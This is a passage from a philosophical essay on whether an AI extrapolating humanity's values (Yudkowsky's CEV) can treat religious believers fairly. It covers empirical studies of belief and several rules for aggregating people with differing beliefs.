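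The study had no question about which outcome participants preferred, so it measures their attitudes only indirectly. It also concerns the value of people believing in God rather than the value of God existing. An atheist could think that religion makes people behave better and still be glad that there is no God.

### Monks who deny the self

Parfit thought that giving up belief in a lasting self should make people less afraid of death, and Buddhist philosophers have long said the same. *Death and the Self* (Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, 2018) tested this by comparing Tibetan monastics in India with lay Tibetans, Buddhists in Bhutan, Hindus in India and Americans. The researchers asked 520 people whether they had a core self that stays the same, and gave 1,585 people a questionnaire about death that included a measure of fear of self-annihilation, or the destruction of the self. They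 also asked 30 senior Tibetan scholars how a good Buddhist ought to answer.

| Group | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tibetan monastics | 1.71 | 5.74 |
| Lay Tibetans | 3.11 | 3.04 |
| Bhutanese Buddhists | 2.99 | 3.63 |
| Indian Hindus | 5.38 | 3.27 |
| Americans | 5.45 | 3.11 (Christian), 3.33 (nonreligious) |
| Scholars' ideal Buddhist | 1.53 | 2.23 |

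The monastics denied the self almost as firmly as the scholars thought they should, yet they feared its destruction far more than any other group did. To cope with death, 95% of them said they drew reassurance from the thought that no self stays the same. Their overall fear of death was higher than the Hindus' but about the same as that of the other groups, so the abstract's claim that they feared death more than any other group is true only of self-annihilation.

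The monastics were also less generous in an imaginary dilemma. Participants could take a medicine that would give them six more months of life or let a stranger have it. Of the 240 monastics who answered, 72.1% said they would keep it even if it would give the stranger more than five extra years. The figure was 34.3% for Hindus, 31.2% for nonreligious Americans and 25.7% for American Christians.

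Nichols and colleagues suspect that the monastics sincerely accept the doctrine but still feel like the same people from year to year, because they remember their past and imagine their future as their own. Tibetan Buddhists distinguish a philosophical belief in the self, which argument can remove, from an innate one that only long meditation can remove. None of the participants were long-term meditators, so the study does not test whether meditation reduces the fear. It also covers only one Buddhist tradition and compares different groups instead of following people as their beliefs changed. People who already feared death may have been more likely to become monks or nuns.

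Even so, the monastics are a useful warning for anyone who wants to extrapolate values from corrected beliefs, because the same correction could lead to different results depending on the method. Suppose the Buddhist doctrine about the self is true. If an AI predicts how a person would feel after accepting it, the result might look like the monastics' 5.74. If the AI instead makes the person's fears fit their beliefs, the result might look more like the scholars' 2.23.

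### What people keep when they leave a religion

People who have left a religion are the closest real cases to our believer. In a 2019 survey reported by Religion News Service, 44% of Americans, and 45% of people across 34 countries, said belief in God was necessary to be moral and have good values. If they were right, we would expect people who leave a religion to lose many of their values.

Van Tongeren, DeWall and colleagues (2020) found that much of what they measured persisted after people left a religion. Their three studies, published as *Religious residue*, compared currently religious, formerly religious and never religious people, using nationally representative samples from the United States, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Hong Kong. In the third study, of 31,604 people, those who had left a religion were still relatively likely to help others, for example by volunteering. According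 to the Templeton Foundation's *Here's How Religion Imprints Us Even When We Walk Away*, former believers also fell between the other two groups on moral attitudes and personal values.

This counts against a rule that drops every value people connect with their religion, at least as a prediction of how people change. But the average could be intermediate because most former believers kept weaker versions of their old values, or because some kept them completely and others gave them up. People also leave religions for many reasons. Someone who stops calling herself a Catholic because of a scandal may still believe in God, so her values may have lasted because she never lost the belief behind them.

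Volunteering may also be a poor guide to views on assisted dying. Young notes in the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest* that plenty of nonreligious people volunteer too, and that being a volunteer can be an important part of anyone's identity. Someone who helped at a food bank for religious reasons can easily find other reasons to continue, but may find it harder to replace a religious reason for refusing a dying patient's request for help to die.

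## Would believers endorse a process that might find their faith false?

An AI might correctly predict what a believer would value after losing her faith, and she might still refuse to let it act on the prediction. Whether her refusal is reasonable depends partly on how the AI came to exclude God from its account of the world. Imagine two historians who study the reports that Jesus rose from the dead. One rules out miracles before she reads anything, so no testimony could persuade her. The other thinks a resurrection very unlikely but would change her mind if the testimony were good enough. A Christian can fairly complain that the first historian has assumed her conclusion. He may think the second starts from too low a probability, but he can't fairly accuse her of assuming her conclusion.

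If an AI's designers gave God's existence a probability of zero, or told it to treat every religious experience as a malfunction, it would assume that a believer's faith was false. If it instead weighed the evidence, it might discover that her faith was false, or that it was true. The formula Arbital uses, that we should know "everything the AI knew", fits both designs because it leaves open how the AI reached its view of God.

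People can also endorse a process in advance, before anyone knows its result, or afterwards, by accepting the result once it is known. Two neighbours who ask a surveyor to settle their boundary have endorsed the process in advance, but the one who loses a strip of garden may still call the surveyor incompetent. Endorsement afterwards is weak support on its own because a process can produce its own approval, as when people successfully indoctrinated by a cult are glad of it, which they usually are.

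### What cautious terrorists would advise

Yudkowsky argues that believers should accept extrapolation in advance. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers brilliant enough to build a superintelligent AI that does what they intend. They have the usual al-Qaeda morals, but they know they are not wise, and they dread building something that would horrify future Muslim scholars. One of them suggests imagining that an atheistic American Jew is writing such an AI, and asking what advice they could give him so that even he would not ruin the future of Islam.

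One colleague suggests telling the atheist to study the Qur'an and do what it says, but another points out that he would never take this advice. They need advice that an atheist could accept and that would still lead him out of his errors, and they could best persuade him by showing that he would want them to follow it too. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell the atheist not to trust his present self, and to extrapolate a version of himself who knew more and thought faster. They would also tell him to include the whole world, since they couldn't expect him to include only Muslims. Because Muslims make up only about a quarter of humanity, they might want him to extrapolate far enough for everyone else to see the truth of Islam.

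The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), using the example of a member of the Taliban and a member of the Swedish Humanist Association. Neither would be happy with a compromise, such as letting girls go to school for only a few years. But the Taliban member can reason that if his religion is true and there are good grounds for accepting it, people would accept it once they were less prejudiced and had studied scripture longer. The humanist expects the same improvements to lead people to her principles. Each can therefore support extrapolation without giving anything up, and neither has a reason to fight the other for control of the AI.

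The Taliban member needs both of his assumptions. On Plantinga's account, for instance, even if Christianity were true, an extrapolation that gave people only more information and time to think could still lead them to reject it.

The argument also depends on people doubting themselves. A group sure it was right could get what it wanted more reliably by programming its own doctrine into the AI. Yudkowsky sets aside people like the imaginary Dennis, who thinks he should own the world, and considers only projects whose members fear they may be mistaken. He says he doesn't know whether even these projects would find something to fight over.

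### Two confident people and a fallible process

Expecting to win is a good reason to endorse a process in advance, but it doesn't commit anyone to the result. Suppose, as before, that the believer thinks there is a 95% chance that God exists and the unbeliever thinks there is a 1% chance. Both think that an AI would reach the right answer about God 90% of the time, whichever answer is right. The believer then sees an 86% chance that the AI will agree with her, and the unbeliever sees an 89% chance that it will agree with him, so both might happily let it decide.

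If the AI concludes that there is no God, the believer's odds that God exists fall from 19:1 to 19:9, a probability of 0.68. She should therefore think that the AI has probably made one of its rare mistakes. The unbeliever would think the same if the AI concluded that God exists.

| How often both think the AI is right | Believer's probability for God if the AI says no | Unbeliever's probability for God if the AI says yes |
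| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| 95% | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 99% | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 99.9% | 0.02 | 0.91 |

Neither of them is being stubborn. The AI could change the believer's mind only if she thought it was right more than 95% of the time, and the unbeliever would need to think it was right more than 99% of the time. It is hard to see how the AI could earn that much trust, because nobody can check its answers about God the way people can check its record in chemistry or chess.

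A believer who takes herself to *know* that God exists might even decide in advance to ignore whatever the AI finds. Anything she knows is true, so any evidence against it must be misleading. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised this as a puzzle about knowledge in general. Gilbert Harman replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Once the believer has heard a strong argument against God, she may no longer know that God exists, in which case she can't use that knowledge to dismiss the argument.

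### Keeping the result from the programmers

As a safeguard, Yudkowsky considers a "Last Judge", someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acts on it and answer only yes or no. But he doubts that people in the past should have a veto over the future. If Americans in 1800 could have seen the year 2000, some would have been glad that slavery had ended. But most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there.

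He applies the same reasoning to al-Qaeda programmers. If a safe design required a Last Judge, he would advise them to surround it with many safeguards. "I don't want them to discover that we'll all end up as atheists", he writes. He would rather they kept imagining that Islam would triumph, so that they would not be tempted to interfere.

Yudkowsky does not propose lying to anyone, and he accepts the same rule for himself, so an atheist programmer who feared that extrapolation would turn everyone into a Muslim would have no right to adjust it either. But the programmers in his story go along with extrapolation because they expect a result that he thinks they will not get, so they may not really be consenting to it.

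A patient in a drug trial can consent without knowing whether she is taking the drug or a placebo, because the doctors have told her about both possibilities. Her consent counts even if she is privately sure that she has the drug. In the same way, a Muslim's confidence that Islam will win does not undermine his agreement, provided he knows that mass atheism is a possible result. Two people can bet fairly on a face-down card while each thinks the other is making a mistake, unless one of them has already seen the card. So the al-Qaeda programmers' consent would count if nobody had yet looked at the outcome, but not if somebody had seen a world of atheists and told them only that things had gone well.

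Even then, a few programmers can't consent for nearly two billion Muslims. Yudkowsky says CEV has an escape hatch for everyone, because the AI would replace itself with something else or shut down if our extrapolated wishes were that no AI should act on them. He even imagines it failing harmlessly because it finds that humans wouldn't want "a mere machine without an immortal soul" to predict them.

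The escape hatch is less reassuring for a believer than it sounds, because it depends on what her extrapolated self would want. If that self has lost her faith, she has also lost her religious reasons for stopping the machine. The believer's present wishes count only at an earlier stage, when the AI asks which of her desires and traits she wants it to take into account. She could ask it to leave her faith alone. Yudkowsky might call her volition muddled, as he does Fred's if Fred refuses to consider that the diamond could be in box B and would still be bewildered to find box A empty. But if there is no afterlife, the believer will never discover her mistake, as Fred would on opening box A.

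She might also never learn what the AI had concluded. Yudkowsky thinks an AI would harm people by arguing with them, or even by showing them its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. He says that CEV has no moral authority and that nobody has to change their opinions to match it. The believer could keep her faith while living under rules that partly rest on its being false. Nobody would try to convert her, but she could not answer the AI's argument because she would never hear it.

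### Forbidden what-ifs

Some believers might be unwilling even to consider the question. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) gave 225 undergraduates a series of what-ifs. Some students read what-ifs about the life of Jesus, such as that he would not have died on the cross if Pilate had gone on finding no fault in him, or that the apostles would have wrongly concluded he had risen if Joseph of Arimathea had taken his body from the tomb. Other students read claims with similar logic but no religious content, such as that a judge who finds no fault in a defendant is very unlikely to convict. A questionnaire measured how fundamentalist each student's Christian beliefs were.

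Students rated how hard each scenario was to imagine and whether the consequence would follow. On a nine-point scale of resistance, fundamentalists who read the religious what-ifs averaged 7.4, compared with 5.4 for students with moderate scores on the questionnaire. They were also the most outraged at an author said to endorse such ideas, scoring 5.40, against 3.31 for fundamentalists who read the non-religious versions. Fundamentalism made no difference to how students reacted to the non-religious claims. After reading the religious what-ifs, fundamentalists were especially likely to say they would do more for religious causes over the next year.

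Tetlock and colleagues call this last reaction moral cleansing. They think people can feel tainted after merely entertaining a forbidden thought, and then try to reaffirm their loyalties. But one fundamentalist's comment, that God "foresaw and foreclosed these possibilities", suggests a simpler explanation for the resistance scores. Someone who believes God planned the crucifixion ought to think that Pilate could not easily have prevented it. This explains the outrage and the new commitment to the church less well.

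The students had to imagine a different past rather than assess evidence against their faith, and they reported only what they intended to do. Still, if an AI company asked devout people what they would want if Christianity were false, some might get angry, and some might become more devout.

Non-religious convictions can provoke similar reactions. In another experiment, people recommended home insurance prices based on the risk in different areas and then learned that the riskier areas had mostly black residents. Of 52 racial liberals, 27 cut their prices, compared with 2 of 48 conservatives. Liberals who had unknowingly set prices by race also became more eager to join a rally for racial equality. An AI that was open to discovering that some people matter less than others might offend unbelievers just as much.

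These reactions can soften. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a trade-off that had outraged them when someone presents it as routine, or as a tragic choice between two things that matter deeply. In earlier work, he found that opponents of organ sales qualified their opposition once convinced that the sales would save lives and would not force poor people to sell. This is both encouraging and worrying for anyone seeking believers' consent. Calling the process "helping people to understand God better" might win far more support than calling it "testing whether God exists", even if the AI did the same thing.

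People who stay calm may refuse too. Suppose the believer has to choose between her faith and the principle that she should believe whatever a wiser, better-informed version of herself would believe. People who work on AI tend to assume she would choose the principle, perhaps because they would. Some AI safety researchers are gloomier and think most people would keep the belief that matters most to them and drop the principle. If an AI told her that her wiser self would be an atheist, she might decide the AI was faulty and switch to one that agreed with her. She might also use AI to protect her faith, by having it filter what her children read and prepare an answer to every doubt they might have.

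No one seems to have surveyed believers about this choice, so the gloomier view is a guess, though a plausible one. It does not explain why many people leave the religion they grew up in, sometimes losing friends or a marriage as a result. A believer who rejects the principle may also care about the truth as much as anyone, but doubt that a version of herself without faith would be better informed.

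### Believers who expect inquiry to confirm their faith

Many religious thinkers have welcomed inquiry. The twelfth-century Muslim philosopher Ibn Rushd, known in Europe as Averroes, argued in his *Decisive Treatise* that Muslims capable of philosophy have a duty to study it. He reasoned that truth cannot conflict with truth, so if a proof seems to contradict a passage of scripture, scholars should read the passage figuratively. Muslims who follow this advice have little to fear from research, but the advice also protects the Qur'an from refutation, since a proof would only change how scholars read it. Ibn Rushd did not extend this method to the existence of God, the prophets or the afterlife, and he considered anyone who denied them an unbeliever.

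In 1870, the First Vatican Council declared in *Dei Filius* that faith and reason can never really disagree. It also declared that any claim contrary to the faith is false, and that people who have accepted the faith under the Church's guidance can never have a good reason to question it. A Catholic who accepts all this could let an AI examine the evidence for God without anxiety, because if it concluded that God did not exist, she would think the AI had made a mistake. She could endorse the process in advance, but she could accept only one of its two possible results.

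The Dalai Lama takes a bigger risk in *The Universe in a Single Atom* (2005), where he writes that if science conclusively showed some Buddhist claims to be false, Buddhists would have to accept the findings and abandon the claims. He distinguishes between not finding something and finding that it does not exist, so scientists' failure to detect rebirth would not count as disproof. Someone with this attitude could endorse both the process and an unwelcome result, but only if the AI had refuted the doctrine and not just failed to find evidence for it.

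Faith may make a believer reluctant to investigate even if she doesn't fear the answer. The American philosopher Lara Buchak argued in 2012 that having faith in a claim involves being willing to act on it without first looking for more evidence. A husband who has faith in his wife doesn't hire a detective to follow her, even if he is sure the detective would find nothing. Buchak thinks such faith can be rational if the evidence is already strong and waiting for more has drawbacks. A believer might feel that asking an AI to check whether her faith is true would itself be a failure of trust.

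### Justifying laws to improved citizens

In a closely related debate, political philosophers disagree about whether we can justify a law to people by showing that improved versions of them would accept it. John Rawls and other defenders of public reason hold that citizens should justify laws to one another with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Real citizens reject many good reasons, so these philosophers have to describe people as more reasonable than some of them are.

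The Christian philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff objects to this. According to the Mises Institute's *Understanding Liberal Democracy*, a review of his book of the same name, he thinks the heart of liberal democracy is "the equal right to full political voice" within constitutional limits, and he asks whether public reason isn't a remarkably condescending view of one's fellow citizens. The review also complains that under public reason only people with "reasonable" outlooks count, and that an outlook is reasonable if it accepts public reason. If an unbeliever told a believer that a law permitting assisted dying is justified to her because she would accept it if she knew more, she would probably find this insulting, as he would if she said the same about a ban.

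Wolterstorff would instead let people argue for laws with whatever reasons they like, including religious ones, and then vote. He thinks the losers have no complaint if they had a fair chance to make their case and the law violates nobody's rights. A believer who loses a vote on assisted dying can campaign again next year. If an AI extrapolates her wishes, it gives her vote to somebody she has never been and might not want to become. Yudkowsky expects CEV to give way to direct voting once people's decisions match what they would want on reflection. Wolterstorff might well object that this lets people vote only once they agree with their improved selves.

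Two defenders of public reason, Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier, think that whether idealizing people insults them depends on how far we go. In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), Gaus credits people only with the reasons they would see after a respectable amount of good reasoning, not after perfect reasoning with unlimited information. Vallier defends a similar moderate idealization in *Liberal Politics and Public Faith* (2014). Ignoring an objection that rests on a misread table of hospital statistics, for example, is hardly condescending. Vallier also lets religious reasons count in politics if they are intelligible, which means other people can see that a believer is justified in holding them by her own standards, even if they don't share those standards.

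This is the best reply to Wolterstorff, but it gives little support to the idea that information would dissolve religious disagreements. Many believers have already reasoned a fair amount about God. After moderate idealization, a believer would probably still believe and still oppose assisted dying, and an unbeliever would still support it. If an AI changes people less, they can more easily accept what it does on their behalf, but more of their disagreements remain.

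Moderate idealization may also favour one side. Gaus and Vallier think that the state needs a justification for coercing people but not for leaving them alone. The unbeliever's reasons could therefore defeat a ban on assisted dying. The believer's reasons could defeat a law that forced religious doctors to take part, but they could not justify a ban that the unbeliever had sufficient reason to reject. The believer would answer that the state does not leave everyone alone when it lets doctors end patients' lives.

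The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas idealizes the discussion instead of the people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, some philosophers read him as saying that only an idealized practice of argument, inclusive and free of coercion, can establish which moral and political norms are valid. A believer might prefer this because she could take part without first having her faith removed or repaired. But if the participants keep their starting points, an ideal discussion about God could go on forever.

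### Why listen to someone you have never been?

Even if the believer could meet her fully informed self, she might wonder why she should take that self's advice. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), the philosopher David Sobel argued that nobody could have all the knowledge such an adviser needs. To compare two lives properly, the adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside, and some lives depend on ignorance of the alternatives. Sobel gives the example of an Amish person who does not know what the rest of society has to offer. Someone who remembers several modern lives can't experience the world as that person does. Similarly, the believer's adviser would need to know what it is like never to have doubted God, which she can't feel while she remembers losing her faith.

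An AI could try giving a person one life at a time, erasing her memory after each and restoring all the memories at the end. But she would then have to judge all these lives from a single point of view, and it is not clear whose. Sobel also worried that a fully informed person might see her ordinary life as we would see our own after a severe brain injury, and conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead. Railton asks what the fully informed person would want if she were about to take her ordinary self's place, but this may not help, because some people say they would rather die than live with such an injury.

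Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that a fully informed adviser might lack authority over the person being advised. What a person finds convincing depends on her character and on what she already cares about. An adviser who had taken in every possible life would have a very different character, and the actual person might see no reason to care what that adviser thought. Lonnie can easily see why he should listen to Lonnie-Plus, who knows about dehydration, but a believer may not see why she should listen to an adviser who shares her childhood memories but is an atheist.

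Sobel's later paper *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) defends a more modest use of idealization. We want things as we imagine them, so learning what they are really like helps us judge whether we want them. Someone who dreams of becoming a surgeon should give weight to what she would think after a month in an operating theatre. By the same reasoning, the believer should give weight to what she would think after spending time with dying patients and their families. She would learn a great deal about assisted dying, but not whether the patients' lives belong to God.

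Rosati herself gives the most promising reply in *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996). She proposes that what someone would want under improved conditions matters only if she would care about it now, when she is thinking calmly and not overlooking anything obvious. The adviser's authority then comes from the actual person's endorsement in advance. The believer might care what she would think after learning more medicine and studying scripture for ten years, but not what she would think after a procedure that treated prayer as a mistake. As with Yudkowsky's question about wisdom, the unbeliever would choose different improvements, so the two advisers might disagree about God as much as the people they advise.

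### What religious people want from AI

AI researchers could underestimate how much religion matters to believers. Much early work on AI safety came out of the effective altruism movement, and 86% of those who answered its 2019 survey said they were atheist, agnostic or non-religious. Researchers with this background may think of human values mostly as safety, comfort and freedom, and forget that a devout Christian or Muslim can care more about reaching heaven than about anything an AI could do for her on earth. It would also be difficult to train an AI to help her reach heaven, because its developers have no examples of people known to have done so.

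The opposite worry is that an AI might respect religious values too blindly. If it noticed that someone valued her faith, it might steer her away from anything that could weaken it, and lock in beliefs she would have wanted to correct. This might serve someone who values having faith for its own sake. But a believer who cares about God probably would not want to go on worshipping someone who did not exist, so for her, faith is a derived value, and an AI that shielded it from all evidence would not be helping her.

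The Gospel Coalition's *My Manifesto on AI and Religion*, from an American evangelical organization, is about chatbots rather than extrapolation, but it gives some idea of what one group of believers might accept. Its writer does not want AI models to rule on whether Jesus rose from the dead. Christians might like hearing that he probably did, but not hearing from the same model that Muhammad and Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, were probably true prophets. The writer also dislikes answers that list what Christians, Muslims, Jews and sceptics each think, because they are too short and make every view look equally strong.

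The manifesto recommends that the model say it is answering from the perspective of historic Christianity, present the Christian case in several hundred words, including replies to sceptics, and then offer to discuss other perspectives. Scholars from each religion would help supply the training material. Where a religion's followers disagree, the model would summarize their different views.

This writer would rather let religions compete for people's belief, though Bostrom's argument might lead us to expect a confident Christian to be happy to let a sufficiently wise AI decide. Some of the writer's reasons are practical, since the manifesto warns AI companies about lawsuits and the loss of public trust. A general dislike of AI is not among the reasons. In a large survey, the writer and the political scientist Ryan Burge found that actively religious people had the highest confidence in AI.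 One obvious weakness of the proposal is that someone who sincerely wants to know whether the resurrection happened would get only one side's case unless she asked for more. The proposal also doesn't help an AI that has to act and can't hand the question back to the user.

A different objection comes from the Vatican's January 2025 note *Antiqua et Nova*, which says that humans, unlike machines, are moral agents, and warns that people who turn to AI for the meaning they should seek in God risk idolatry. A Catholic who took this seriously could refuse to let an AI work out what humanity should want, even if she were certain that it would find in favour of the Church. Yudkowsky also insists that his AI would not be a god and that nobody should treat it as one. The Catholic might reply that people will find it hard to remember that a machine that sets the rules for the whole world is not a god.

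## Can an AI's goal be specified without taking a side on religion?

An AI that extrapolates the believer's wishes has to form some view about God before it can work out what she would want. Its designers might prefer a goal that lets it serve both the believer and the unbeliever without deciding which is mistaken. They could start with a bet, as people often do when they disagree about facts.

### Giving more weight to better predictions

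Suppose two people with different values own a machine together. They would presumably want its policy to be Pareto optimal, so that no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other. Harsanyi proved that if the owners share the same beliefs, such a policy maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) showed that this is not true when their beliefs differ.

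In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure it will see a green one. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy. A robot that maximized a fixed weighted sum of their values could not follow it, because the colour makes no difference to how much either of them would enjoy the cake.

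Critch proved that a Pareto-optimal machine must judge how well an action serves each owner by that owner's own beliefs. It must also multiply each owner's weight by the probability that the owner gave to what the machine has observed. After observing o, it chooses the action that maximizes:

w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁(U₁ | o) + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂(U₂ | o)

Here w₁ is the first owner's starting weight, P₁(o) is the probability she gave to o, and E₁(U₁ | o) is how good she would expect the result to be by her own values. Suppose the owners start with equal weights of 0.5, and the machine observes something that the first gave a probability of 0.9 and the second gave 0.1. Multiplying each owner's weight by her probability gives 0.45 and 0.05, and rescaling these to add up to one gives new weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If both had given the observation a probability of 0.5, their weights would not change. *Negotiable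 Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) later described a simple agent that works this way and tested it in a simple environment.

Critch also gives an example in which Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80% sure they won't. If they start with equal weights and the Horsemen do not appear, Alice's weight falls to one-ninth. She has no reason to complain of prejudice, because the machine was not built on the assumption that she was wrong, and her weight would have risen if she had been right.

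Most beliefs about an afterlife don't predict anything so soon. Hick's two travellers expect the same things around the next corner, so a machine that watched them walk would never change their weights. The same is nearly true of the believer and the unbeliever who watched a long series of cases of suffering, since they made almost identical forecasts while moving further apart about God. If they had started with equal weights, she would have ended with 0.5025 and he with 0.4975. (She gains slightly because he had given a 1% chance to a hypothesis that forecast the cases badly.)

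A belief that predicts an event at no definite date would lose influence slowly. Suppose a Christian thinks the Last Judgement has a one in a thousand chance of happening in any given year, and an unbeliever gives it no chance. If both sides started with a weight of 0.5, the Christian side's weight would fall to 0.27 after a thousand years without a Last Judgement. If the Last Judgement then happened, the unbelieving side's weight would fall to zero, because that side had given no probability to what the machine observed.

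So on assisted dying, the starting weights would determine almost everything, and somebody has to choose them. Pareto optimality does not help with this choice because, as Critch points out, a policy that serves one owner and ignores the other is also Pareto optimal.

The result also assumes that each owner knows what the other believes and still doesn't want to change their mind. Critch and Russell (2017) call this assumption critical in *Servant of Many Masters*. It is hard to meet in religious disagreements. If a believer has had an experience of God, an unbeliever who hasn't might want to treat her belief as evidence before agreeing to any bet. Critch also warns that owners may exaggerate how much the machine's decisions affect them. A religious owner could claim that a law puts people's souls at risk, and it is hard to think of a larger claim.

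Some people would object that a devout woman who forecasts elections and harvests badly would lose some of her say over when doctors may end a life, even though her mistakes had nothing to do with that question. Critch admits that it is a little counterintuitive to reward good predictions with attention to the predictor's values. He answers that both owners would agree to this in advance, because each expects to gain from the deal. A Muslim might reply that the deal is a bet, and that Islam forbids gambling.

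### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

An outsider might also doubt that Alice and Bob's agreement about the cake is a good one. They agree only because each expects the other to lose. Whatever colour the cake turns out to be, one of them will get 30 and the other nothing, when they could have had 20 each.

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015), written in 1997, describes a poor country with old traditions and a clean environment that must decide whether to have a bridge built to a richer neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they think it will bring a flood of foreign goods and sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The rest love their way of life and think the bridge will leave it intact while adding a little convenience, because the neighbour's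 businessmen won't be interested in so small a country. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that an international organization should not treat this as a reason to pay for it.

None of these people is irrational. Mongin argues that an outsider who wants to respect their preferences can rely only on their reasons, and those reasons conflict. He concludes only that their agreement gives the organization no guidance, not that it should refuse to build the bridge.

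Some agreements between people of different faiths don't depend on their differences in belief. A believer may support better pain relief because she sees the patient as a child of God, and an unbeliever may support it because he wants the suffering to stop. Each would still support it if they came to share the other's belief, so it doesn't matter who is right. The people in Mongin's country, by contrast, would stop agreeing as soon as they had the same expectations about the bridge.

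Bostrom's argument for extrapolation seems to have the same problem as the bridge example. The Taliban member and the humanist each support extrapolation because they expect their own side to win. If they agreed on who would win, at least one would probably withdraw support. Mongin would not count their agreement as a reason to go ahead.

A weaker test, from the economists Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, is more favorable to Bostrom. An agreement passes if everyone expects to gain under their own beliefs and there is also a single belief under which everyone would expect to gain. Suppose the Taliban member and the humanist each value complete victory at 30, an even compromise at 20, a ruinous fight for control of the AI at 5 and defeat at 0. If both believed that extrapolation gave each side an even chance of victory, each would expect 15 from it, which is better than fighting. But to prefer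 extrapolation to the compromise, each would have to expect to win more than two-thirds of the time, and no shared belief can give both of them those odds. So the test supports extrapolation over fighting but not over compromise.

### Acting only when every belief gives the same verdict

An AI could try to avoid these problems by taking only actions that would be good according to every party's beliefs. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) proposes a rule of this kind for economic policy and illustrates it with a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, about what was inside a pillow. Stiglitz was 90% sure that it was natural down, and Wilson was 90% sure that it was not. The loser would pay the winner $100. They had to cut the pillow open to find out who was right, and the winner would pay $50 to replace it. Each expected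 to gain $35 on average.

A planner can see that the bet is wasteful without knowing what is in the pillow, because the $100 only moves from one man to the other and together they lose $50 whoever wins. Under the belief-neutral criterion, one outcome is better than another if its expected total welfare is at least as high under every reasonable belief and higher under at least one. By default, the reasonable beliefs are those of the people involved and every weighted average of them.

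Religious wars can resemble the pillow bet. If two armies each believe that God will give them victory, both may prefer to fight. But under any single belief about who will win, at least one side loses and the fighting harms both. An AI could condemn such a war without deciding whose God exists, if neither side valued fighting for its own sake.

The criterion could not rank a law permitting assisted dying against one prohibiting it, because the believer and the unbeliever would expect opposite results. Suppose both accept that permitting it would do 10 units of good if human life does not belong to God, and 15 units of harm if it does. The unbeliever, who gives God's existence a probability of 0.01, would expect a net benefit of 9.75 units, while the believer, who gives it a probability of 0.95, would expect a net harm of 13.75 units.

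Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that their ranking is incomplete, and they advise planners not to intervene in the market when it doesn't rank the options. For an AI, this would presumably mean leaving the existing law alone. In a country that bans assisted dying, that would satisfy the believer but not the unbeliever, and where assisted dying is legal, the reverse would be true. The AI would be protecting whichever side had won the last vote, even though it had not taken a side on religion.

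The designers also have to decide which beliefs are reasonable. Brunnermeier and colleagues let the planner exclude a belief that she knows to be wrong. A secular designer who excluded belief in God would immediately get a verdict on assisted dying that favours the unbeliever. But if the designer excludes no one's beliefs, the AI may hardly ever act, because among eight billion people there is probably someone who sincerely thinks that vaccines or hospitals offend God gravely enough to outweigh all the good they do.

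Brunnermeier and colleagues designed the criterion for cases in which a planner is sure that some people are misreading evidence, for example because they are overconfident. They left out people who reason well from different priors, and religious disagreement may be partly between such people. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) builds on their work and examines which belief a planner should use if she worries that people's own beliefs are distorted, so economists still treat the question as open.

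Even a belief that everyone shares can be the wrong one to act on. Mongin imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it, put it back and say whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely odd or even. If both say odd, each must have drawn a white ball, so anyone who hears both answers should conclude that the total is two, which is even.

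Something similar could happen with private religious experiences. Suppose two people each start with a probability of 0.1 that God exists, and each has a striking experience that is four times as likely if God exists as if God doesn't. Each ends up at 0.31. Someone who knew about both experiences, and had reason to treat them as independent, would reach 0.64. The belief-neutral criterion would use only 0.31, because any average of 0.31 and 0.31 is 0.31.

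### If the faith is true, do this

The believer and the unbeliever might still agree on a conditional instruction to forbid assisted dying if human life belongs to God and permit it otherwise. Neither has to concede anything, because she expects the AI to end up forbidding it and he expects the AI to end up permitting it. Their agreement isn't spurious, because unlike the one between the Taliban member and the humanist, it would last even if one of them changed their mind about God.

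But the AI has to act without knowing which part applies. If it waits for proof, it may never act. If it weighs the possible results using the figures above, it should permit assisted dying when the probability that God exists is below 0.4 and forbid it when the probability is higher. Whoever sets that probability therefore decides whether assisted dying is allowed.

The designers might try to combine the two people's own probabilities. The simplest method, which Mongin calls popular, is to average them. For 0.95 and 0.01 this gives 0.48, so the AI would forbid assisted dying. Another common method multiplies the two people's odds and takes the square root. This gives a probability of about 0.30, so the AI would permit it. Neither method is obviously neutral, and the choice between them determines whether the AI permits assisted dying.

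The size of the possible harm matters as much as its probability. If permitting assisted dying would do 1,500 units of harm instead of 15, perhaps because someone might lose eternal life, even the 1% probability the unbeliever gives it would be enough to forbid it. An infinite harm would outweigh any ordinary benefit at any probability above zero. Followers of different religions could then compete to describe the worst punishment, and the AI would need a way to limit the stakes without assuming which religion was true.

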